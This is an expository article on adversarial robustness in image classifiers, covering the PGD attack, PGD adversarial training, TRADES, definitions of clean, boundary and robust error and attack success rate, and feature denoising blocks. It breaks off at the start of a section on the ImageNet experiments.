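# Attack success and clean error under feature denoising and PGD adversarial training

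## Adversarial perturbations, projected gradient descent and the measures of robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model's output wrong. Most of the research concerns image recognition, where the change is often too faint for a person to notice, yet a network that names nearly every ordinary picture correctly can fail on nearly every perturbed one. PGD adversarial training, a well-known defence, trains a network on images that an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) has already perturbed. Feature denoising, another well-known defence, adds filters inside a network trained that way to suppress the disturbance that the perturbation causes in its intermediate layers. Networks with these defences resist attack far better than ordinary ones, but they also make more mistakes on unperturbed images, and many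 more in the versions published between 2017 and 2019. How closely these two effects are connected depends partly on how one defines resistance to attack.

### Classifiers, budgets and threat models

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, usually three for each pixel, and computes a score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Nearly all the figures in this field come from two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, with 10,000 of them forming the test set. ImageNet is much harder. It has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 validation images on which researchers usually test.

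In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each input value of an ImageNet picture by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet assigned the picture to a different class. Many later papers repeat this demonstration. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they allowed a much larger change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A type of network with a test error of about 1% then misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

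The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the usual ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 in one paper is 8/255, or about 0.031, in another. The common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. On ImageNet, evaluations of the 2018 defences used 16/255, while RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses 4/255, so results from the two settings are not comparable.

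Every perturbation budget ε assumes that the true class stays the same, which is false if ε is large enough. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image into a plain grey square, and that 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. They also concede that real attackers are not limited to small changes per pixel. They study the per-pixel limit anyway because it is exact, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

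The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class. In principle untargeted attacks are easier, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but it is less clear by how much. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that hitting a chosen class required only a little extra distortion, and that this extra amount shrank as image resolution rose. Carlini and colleagues add that attacking every wrong class in turn sometimes beats a single untargeted attack, because the two procedures act on different scores.

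A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how each pixel affects the output. Black-box attackers lack this access, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides their attacks into three types. Some attackers build perturbations on a substitute model and hope they also fool the target, some query the target and see its output probabilities, and some query it but see only the predicted class.

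Attacks are much stronger when the attacker has access to the defended network itself. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports the accuracy of one defended CIFAR-10 network under seven steps of projected gradient descent. The network classified 50.0% of the images correctly when the attacker used the network itself, 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images. Its accuracy without an attack was 87.3%, so the last attack lowered it by only 1.3 percentage points. Defences therefore have to be tested against white-box attacks, and preferably against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence under test.

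### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model. Suppose, for example, that a classifier takes 100 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.03, or about 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

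To lower the total, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by 0.03. Each change lowers the total by only 0.003, but together the hundred changes lower it by 0.3. An image that scored +0.2, and so was classified as a cat by a fairly comfortable margin, now scores −0.1 and is classified as a dog, though no pixel has changed visibly. In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

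Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.03, a tenth of the shift the attacker produces. This is why a model can classify noisy photographs correctly and still fail under attack.

The formula's value also grows with n while the largest change to any pixel stays fixed, which would make larger images easier to attack. However, extra pixels may also carry extra evidence for the right class, raising the clean score as well as the amount by which an attacker can change it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did find larger images easier to attack when they tested the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The distortion per pixel that an attack needed for a fixed success rate fell as resolution rose. Their experiments don't establish whether the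 geometry of large inputs or the design of the networks is responsible.

### The PGD attack

To attack a linear model, one needs only the signs of its weights to know which way to move each pixel. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but it has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's loss (a number that is high when the model gives the true class a low probability) changes as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier, this is the worst permitted perturbation. In their test on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised a linear model's error from 1.6% to 99%.

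For a deep network one step is a crude approximation, since the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at the far edge of the budget. PGD takes many small steps and looks at the gradient afresh after each. Mądry and colleagues give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its true class, θ the network's weights, L the loss, ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels, and α the step size. The operator Π projects an image onto the nearest permitted one.

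1. Start from a random image within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, set it back to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times and check the class that the network now predicts.

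With the settings Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel with an original value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the random start is 103 and the gradient is positive for three steps, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection puts it back to 108. If changes to the other pixels have by then turned the gradient negative, the next step lowers the pixel to 106, a correction the one-step method cannot make.

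Projected gradient descent is called "descent" even though an untargeted attack raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. A targeted attack is literally descent, since it lowers the loss computed for the class the attacker wants.

More steps make a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An attacker can also restart PGD from other random points and keep any perturbation that succeeds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and they used the same argument to justify training on images generated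 by PGD. The evidence is good but covers only the networks they tried, and even there restarts strengthened the attack a little. Their MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps.

A failed attack therefore proves less than a successful one, because a better search might have found an adversarial image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that the share of images on which all attacks fail is an upper bound on the share that is really safe. To make this bound reasonably tight, researchers mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that is also the standard test on RobustBench. Computing the true share is generally infeasible. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient method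 for it is known.

PGD increases the loss, but a higher loss does not necessarily produce a wrong prediction. Wei and colleagues use the term "pseudo-attack" for a perturbation that raises the loss without changing the predicted class. The measures below are based only on predicted classes.

### Clean error, robust error, boundary error and attack success

The following measures assume a fixed test set and threat model. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the model classifies correctly, and clean error is the rest. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, and robust error is the rest. Boundary error is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly when clean but incorrectly under some permitted perturbation. It is called boundary error because these images lie on the correct side of the decision boundary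 but within ε of it.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tie the three errors together:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error, which do not overlap. Leaving an image unchanged counts as a permitted perturbation, so every image that the model misclassifies when clean is also a robust error. The remaining robust errors are boundary errors, meaning images that the model classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies under some permitted perturbation.

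Attack success rate, in the sense used from here on, is the share of correctly classified clean images that the attack turns into errors. Its numerator is the boundary error (or as much of it as the attack finds) and its denominator is the clean accuracy, so

attack success rate = boundary error / clean accuracy = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state the same relation, rearranged, as accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore have very different accuracy under attack.

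For example, suppose a model classifies 650 of 1,000 clean images correctly and still classifies 430 of those 650 correctly under attack.

| Measure | Images counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 350 wrong without any attack | 1,000 | 35% |
| Robust error | 570 wrong at first or under attack | 1,000 | 57% |
| Boundary error | 220 right at first, wrong under attack | 1,000 | 22% |
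| Attack success rate | the same 220 | 650 | about 34% |

The 35% clean error and 22% boundary error add up to the 57% error under attack only because the 430 images still classified correctly after the attack all come from the original 650. If one attacks all 1,000 images and scores the perturbed versions, a few that the model had misclassified may land on the right class by accident. Ten such accidents would raise the accuracy under attack to 44% and lower the apparent boundary error to 21%. Wei and colleagues and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this by counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The accuracy formula of Dong and colleagues includes every image, so figures computed from it can be slightly off.

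Zhang and colleagues also built a toy problem that illustrates extreme cases of the identity. Inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, cut into strips of width ε whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a clean error of 0, but every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half of them, but no perturbation can change its output, so its boundary error is 0 and its robust error is 50%. The second classifier is therefore better by robust error, and its attack success rate is 0.

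### One name, several denominators

Published attack success rates do not all follow the definition above. Dong and colleagues use two formulas in the same paper. For untargeted attacks, they divide by the number of images the model first classified correctly. For targeted attacks, they count every image that ends up in the attacker's chosen class and divide by all images, including those the model initially misclassified. On the 1,000 images above, suppose a targeted attack sends 150 to the chosen class. The paper's formulas would give 15% for that attack and 34% for the untargeted one, and part of the gap would come from dividing by 1,000 for the first and 650 for the second.

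Djilani and colleagues use another version, the share of all images whose predicted class the attack changes. Robust accuracy reflects a model's clean performance as much as its resistance, and they reasonably wanted a measure that does not. But their count includes images that move from one wrong class to another. If 90 of the 350 misclassified images did so, the rate would be (220 + 90) / 1,000, or 31%. This version is close to susceptibility, the share of all inputs, correctly classified or not, whose predicted class some permitted perturbation can change.

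The names of the measures also vary. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) uses "misclassification rate" for the share of changed predictions and reserves "attack success rate", also called "fooling ratio" or "evasion rate", for targeted attacks. Its closest measure to the attack success rate in the table is "attack deterioration", the relative loss of accuracy.

Part of the confusion comes from the definition of an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that papers differ on whether the original input must be correctly classified. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give three definitions: the prediction for the perturbed input differs from the prediction for the original, is wrong for the perturbed input itself, or differs from the original's true class. They observe that the three nearly coincide for a classifier of high accuracy,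 but they diverge for a model with 35% clean error. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) identifies a similar problem with robust error, which combines inputs the model already misclassified with inputs it misclassified only because of the attack. The paper adds a separate boundary measure for the second group.

Even with the denominator settled, a single rate applies to only one perturbation budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists success at a fixed budget and median perturbation size among the criteria that make published attacks hard to compare. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) instead recommends a curve showing how accuracy falls as the budget grows. The curves for two networks can cross. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Dong and colleagues, a network trained with TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from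 their decomposition, was more accurate than a PGD-trained network at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15.

### The pattern in the defended networks

In results from 2017 to 2019, PGD training lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 but raised clean error. Dong and colleagues attacked an ordinary network with a close relative of PGD at a budget of 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to zero, an attack success rate of 100%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network from 87.3% to 48.3%, an attack success rate of about 45%. Mądry and colleagues report that their network architecture reaches 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training, so PGD training raised its clean error from 4.8% to 12.7%.

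Both sides of the pattern are more pronounced on ImageNet. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reported that its best network kept 55.7% accuracy against 10 steps of PGD and 42.6% against 2,000 steps, at a budget of 16 on the 256-level scale. Dong and colleagues measured the network's clean accuracy at 64.3% on a sample of 1,000 images, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary network of a different design. Combining the two papers' figures gives an attack success rate of about 13% for the short attack and 34% for the long one. The earlier count of 1,000 images uses rounded figures for the long attack. Both rates probably make the defence look stronger than it is, because Xie and colleagues gave the attacker a randomly chosen target class for each image. They counted any wrong answer as an error, but an attacker that could aim for the nearest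 wrong class should do at least as well.

On CIFAR-10, the same attack succeeds on every image that an ordinary network classifies correctly, but on fewer than half of those that the PGD-trained network classifies correctly. The long attack on the denoising network succeeds on about a third of the images that network classifies correctly. The defended networks also misclassify roughly one in eight unperturbed images on CIFAR-10 and more than one in three on ImageNet. We still need to explain why lower attack success comes with higher clean error, and how much of the low attack success is real resistance.

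## Training against worst-case perturbations

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered training images. PGD training instead minimises the average loss after an attacker has done as much damage to each image as the perturbation budget permits, so clean error can rise.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues write this aim as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

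min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, S is the set of permitted perturbations and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging δ for a given set of weights, and the trainer solves the outer minimum. Statisticians and engineers had studied such formulas for decades under the name robust optimisation.

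If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify that image, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. This guarantee holds only if the trainer finds the maximum loss, which PGD only approximates, and it covers only the images in the training set.

A single training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, for instance 128 of them.
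2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per image on CIFAR-10.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed, compute how their average loss depends on the weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The labels stay as they were.
4. Discard the perturbed images, draw the next batch and attack the updated network.

The attack has to be repeated because perturbations that work on one set of weights work less well on another. Mądry and colleagues saw no need for several random starts per image, since training uses each image many times, with a new start each time.

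Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and δ is the worst perturbation. The gradient computed with δ fixed then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition strictly holds here, because the networks' components have kinks and the attack finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily.

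### How the objective lets clean error rise

Suppose a network gives a clean photograph of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat, and PGD can lower that to 5%. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, so it is about 0.1 for the clean photograph and 3.0 for the perturbed one. Ordinary training minimizes the clean loss, which is already low, so this photograph changes the network very little. PGD training minimizes the loss on the perturbed photograph instead. As the cat's probability under attack rises, the perturbed photograph moves back to the correct side of the decision boundary, which removes one boundary error.

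Now suppose the same update raises the probability under attack to 40% and lowers the clean probability to 60%. The worst-case loss falls from 3.0 to 0.9, while the clean loss rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The objective includes only the worst-case loss, so the update counts as a large improvement. The model still classifies the clean photograph as a cat, but a harder photograph that started at 55% might be misclassified after a similar change.

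If we count errors instead of losses, the objective becomes robust error, which is the sum of clean error and boundary error. A network with 5% clean error and 95% boundary error has a robust error of 100%. Training that raises clean error to 13% and cuts boundary error to 43% lowers robust error to 56%. The formula adds no special penalty for the additional 8% of images that the network now gets wrong without any attack. The only limit is that clean error can't exceed robust error. A perfect classifier would have neither kind of error, so the formula doesn't explain why this trade-off arises with real images.

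One remedy for the drop in clean accuracy is to include clean images in the training loss. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, describe training on a weighted sum of clean and adversarial loss, and note that putting all the weight on the adversarial loss significantly reduces clean accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) mixes clean images with images perturbed at several budgets. Doubling the sampling weight on clean images raised clean CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% in a smaller network and from 94.2% to 94.6% in a larger one. Accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 rose by 1.4 points in the smaller network but fell by 1.6 in the larger, so the extra clean images had no consistent effect on robustness.

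### Capacity, collapse and the size of the budget

Mądry and colleagues trained a standard CIFAR-10 network and a version with layers ten times as wide, each in three ways. The results, as percentages of test images classified correctly, were:

| Training | Network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
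| One-step | Standard | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| One-step | Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the standard network and 7.9 points for the wide one. Mądry and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of permitted perturbations around the data points, not just the points themselves as an ordinary classifier does, and this may take a much more complicated boundary than a small network can represent.

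The attack success rate ranks these two networks in the wrong order. It is 45.0% for the standard network and 47.5% for the wide one, although the wide network is more accurate both with and without an attack. The standard network has fewer correct answers that an attack can turn into errors.

Poor generalization was also an obstacle, along with limited capacity. The wide network's average loss on perturbed training images was 0.02, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the true class, yet the network classified fewer than half of the perturbed test images correctly.

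Mądry and colleagues report that very small networks trained with PGD predicted one fixed class for every image, even though ordinary training could have made them accurate. Neither CIFAR-10 network in the table collapsed in this way, so the observation must come from the parallel experiments on MNIST digits. Those experiments began with a network that had two and four filters in its convolutional layers, then repeatedly doubled its size.

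The training objective can favor this collapse. A network that ignores its input and assigns each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise it. If a small network that does use its input can't keep its worst-case loss below 2.3, ignoring the input is the better solution. The resulting model is right about one time in ten and has an attack success rate of zero.

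A large enough budget would have the same effect on any network. At a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey, no classifier can beat a constant guess. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which is impossible against a competent attacker. That paper had tested only against the one-step attack.

Mądry and colleagues also tested the same trained networks at different perturbation budgets. At budgets below the one used in training, accuracy was the same or higher. Above it, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined gradually, but the MNIST network's fell sharply just past its training budget of 0.3. The first layer of the MNIST network had learned to threshold pixels, which removes small changes in brightness, and they suspect that the thresholds fitted that exact budget. Good results at one budget are therefore weak evidence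 of good results at a slightly larger one.

### A cheaper attack and its apparent success

The table shows that after one-step training, both networks classified perturbed images better than clean ones but failed on every image under PGD. An earlier experiment on ImageNet had the same problem.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on batches of 32 images, 16 of them perturbed. Each perturbation was a single gradient step towards the class the network rated least likely. They varied its size at random up to 16, because networks trained with a fixed size became robust only to that size. Accuracy against the one-step attack at size 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%.

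An iterative version of the same attack, with 20 small steps, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. The attack success rate on the defended network was thus about 5% when the attacker computed one gradient and about 98% when the attacker computed twenty. Kurakin and colleagues, who reported this failure, had also tried training on iterative attacks, but they gained no robustness and could not prevent a significant drop in clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

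One problem with one-step training is an effect that Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and the computation is so simple that a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. When the researchers trained and tested with this method, accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 87.0% on perturbed ones. Aiming at the least likely class avoids the leak because it does not use the true label, but it did not produce resistance to iterative attacks either.

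The test of different mixtures also measured the effect on clean accuracy. With 4 perturbed images in each batch of 32, clean accuracy was 78.3%, no worse than the baseline of 78.2%. It fell to 77.6% with 16 perturbed images and 76.3% with all 32. Perturbing all 32 images instead of 16 raised one-step accuracy at a budget of 16 by only 0.4 points. Replacing every clean image therefore lowered clean accuracy by nearly two points, even though the attack was too weak to produce lasting resistance. PGD training on CIFAR-10 lowers clean accuracy far more, but this experiment can't show that robustness is possible with a smaller loss, because the network never became robust.

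### TRADES and its weighting parameter

TRADES makes the exchange between clean and boundary error adjustable. Zhang and colleagues give its objective as

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities and x′ is any permitted perturbation of x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the output can move when an attacker perturbs the image, and the parameter 1/λ sets its weight. Later implementations, including the one in *SORA* (2026), use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the second term, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

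The second term doesn't contain the true label. If the network classifies a clean image of a truck as a ship, the second term is lowest when the network also classifies every perturbed version as a ship. TRADES therefore penalises susceptibility on all images, whether or not the network classifies them correctly, and only the first term rewards correct classification. At the clean image, the output difference is at its minimum and has no gradient to follow, so the attack starts from the clean image plus a little random noise.

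As 1/λ approaches zero, the second term disappears and TRADES becomes ordinary training. As 1/λ grows without limit, only stability matters, and the most stable network gives the same output for every input. Zhang and colleagues confirm on their striped line that the objective tends towards the perfectly accurate classifier at the first extreme and the constant one at the second.

They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten settings between the extremes and attacked each trained model with 20 steps of PGD. The table shows six of these settings, with boundary error and attack success rate calculated from their accuracies.

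| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Boundary error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% | 58% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% | 49% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% | 43% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% | 39% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% | 38% |

Clean accuracy falls at every step and accuracy under attack rises, but by less and less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raises accuracy under attack by 11.2. Going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raises accuracy under attack by 0.39, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. Boundary error drops by 1.57 points in that last step, but most of the drop comes from images that the model now misclassifies without an attack.

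On MNIST, the same sweep at a perturbation budget of 0.1 raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because the digits are easier to classify. The loss of clean accuracy from training for robustness therefore depends on the task.

Clean and robust accuracy also depend on the training method. With 1/λ = 1 and a larger network, TRADES reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored lower on both, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% under the same attack. With 1/λ = 6, the more usual setting, TRADES had lower clean accuracy (84.9%) but a larger gain in accuracy under attack (56.6%). *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a rerun, with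 84.3% clean and 40.9% robust accuracy for PGD training, compared with 82.7% and 46.5% for TRADES.

### The same networks under a common test

Comparisons between papers are unreliable when each uses its own attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore tests every model on its leaderboard with AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size with two attacks of other kinds, one of which needs no gradients (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

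RobustBench lists these figures for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 (very slightly less for TRADES). The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 94.78% | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10% | 49% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.84% | 37% |

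PGD training raised clean error by 7.6 points relative to the ordinary network and lowered boundary error by almost 52. The loss of clean accuracy can explain only 7.6 points of that drop, because it leaves the attacker that many fewer correctly classified images to attack. The remaining 44 points are images that the PGD-trained network classifies correctly even under AutoAttack. TRADES added another 2.2 points of clean error and lowered boundary error by a further 11.3 points.

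A loss of 7.6 points is typical. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a related design and found an average gap of 7.59 points. The average was 7.92 points for the 41 models with an exact match. These averages cover models published from 2018 to 2024, and the best recent ones lose much less.

### The computing cost

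Each step of PGD needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. Ordinary training takes one such pair of passes per batch, while adversarial training takes T + 1, one for each of the T attack steps and one for the weight update (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). The seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that it takes roughly four days on a single Titan X graphics card for CIFAR-10. The trained network classifies images in the usual way, so it needs no extra computation after training.

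*Adversarial Training for Free!* proposes a way to avoid most of the added computation. The backward pass used to update the weights can also produce the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation. The method trains on the same batch several times in a row, changing both the weights and the perturbation each time, and makes fewer passes through the whole dataset to compensate. On RobustBench, a network trained this way has 86.11% clean and 41.47% robust accuracy, a little below the PGD-trained network on both. Reducing computation matters more on the much larger ImageNet, where Xie and colleagues had to run full PGD training before they could measure what their denoising filters added.

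## Feature denoising and other changes to a network's features

Feature denoising changes a network's design by adding filters between its layers, whereas PGD training changes only the weights. Xie and colleagues combined the two, so we need to separate the effects of the filters from those of the training, on both resistance to attack and clean error.

### How a perturbation grows inside the network

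A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of grids called feature maps. Each grid, or channel, records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Later layers compute new feature maps from earlier ones, and the last layer turns the final maps into class scores.

Xie and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50's feature maps for clean and perturbed versions of the same pictures. For a clean photograph of a digital clock, one channel in the middle of the network was active mainly in informative regions. After a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 16 on the 256-level scale, the same channel was active across much of the picture, including regions with no relevant content, and the network classified the clock as a space heater. The limit applies to pixels and not to features, so every layer can enlarge the disturbance it receives until the false activations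 outweigh the real ones.

These comparisons are visual. Xie and colleagues found it hard to measure the noise in a way that allowed comparison between networks, because adding a filter and retraining changes the size of all the features. Within a single network the measurement is easier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, divided the change in a layer's features by the size of the clean features:

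Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

fₗ(x) is the features at layer l for the clean image x, and x′ is the perturbed image. They averaged this ratio over 30 images. After they filtered much of the pixel noise out of the perturbed images, the small remainder still grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was nearly as large as the disturbance from the unfiltered images and much larger than that from random noise. A filter that makes an image look clean may therefore do little to improve its classification.

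### The denoising block

Xie and colleagues place their filter inside a denoising block, which consists of a denoising operation, a 1×1 convolution and a skip connection.

The best denoising operation in their tests was non-local means, a method from image processing. It replaces the features at each position with a weighted average of the features at all positions:

yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

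In this formula, xᵢ is the list of channel values at position i, and yᵢ is the filtered list. The sum runs over every position j in the feature map, and C(x) is a normalising factor. The weight f(xᵢ, xⱼ) is large when the two positions have similar features, however far apart they are.

Xie and colleagues tried two versions of the weight. The Gaussian version applies two learned transformations, θ and φ, to the features and sets f to the exponential of θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)/√d, where d is the number of channels. C(x) is the sum of the weights, so the result is a true average. This is the same calculation as self-attention, the central operation in transformer networks. The dot-product version sets f to xᵢ·xⱼ and divides by the number of positions. It has no parameters to learn, but its weights need not add up to 1.

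Averaging helps because errors in different directions cancel, which is also why random noise barely changes a linear classifier's total. If a perturbation moves one channel up or down by 1 at ten similar positions, with no consistent pattern, the average moves by only about 0.3. But an attacker who knows about the filter can try to push all ten positions the same way. If that works, the average moves by the full 1.

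Simpler filters use only a neighbourhood of each position, such as a 3×3 square, and they show most clearly how a filter can remove signal. If a false activation of 9 at a single position is surrounded by zeros, a 3×3 mean filter reduces it to 1 and spreads it over the neighbours, and a median filter removes it. The filters do the same to a 9 that represents a real detail, such as the thin hand of a clock.

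The other two parts of the block limit this damage. The 1×1 convolution multiplies the filtered channel values at each position by a learned matrix, without using values from neighbouring positions. The skip connection then adds the result to the original, unfiltered features. In the simplest case, with one channel and a learned weight of 1, the isolated 9 becomes 9 + 1 = 10, while a 9 in the middle of a broad region of 9s becomes 9 + 9 = 18. The block keeps the isolated activation, which might have been real, but makes the broad pattern almost twice as strong by comparison. Training sets the weights, which determine how much filtering each channel gets.

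Xie and colleagues found that the denoising block needs both its 1×1 convolution and its skip connection. Removing the convolution lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 36.8% under a 100-step attack and from 55.7% to 52.1% under a 10-step attack, slightly below the 52.5% that a network with no denoising blocks reached under the 10-step attack. Without the skip connection, the training loss did not decrease.

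Liao and colleagues measured the loss of signal directly, using filters that clean the image before it reaches the classifier. One was an autoencoder, which compresses the image through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. It lowered the clean accuracy of an Inception v3 classifier from 76.7% to 58.3% because the compression removed fine detail. A second filter had extra connections that carried detail past the narrow layer, and it estimated only the noise to subtract. With that filter, clean accuracy was 75.3%. But against perturbations of size 4 computed without regard to the filter, accuracy was 51.4% with the autoencoder and only 20.0% with the second filter.

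### The ImageNet experiments

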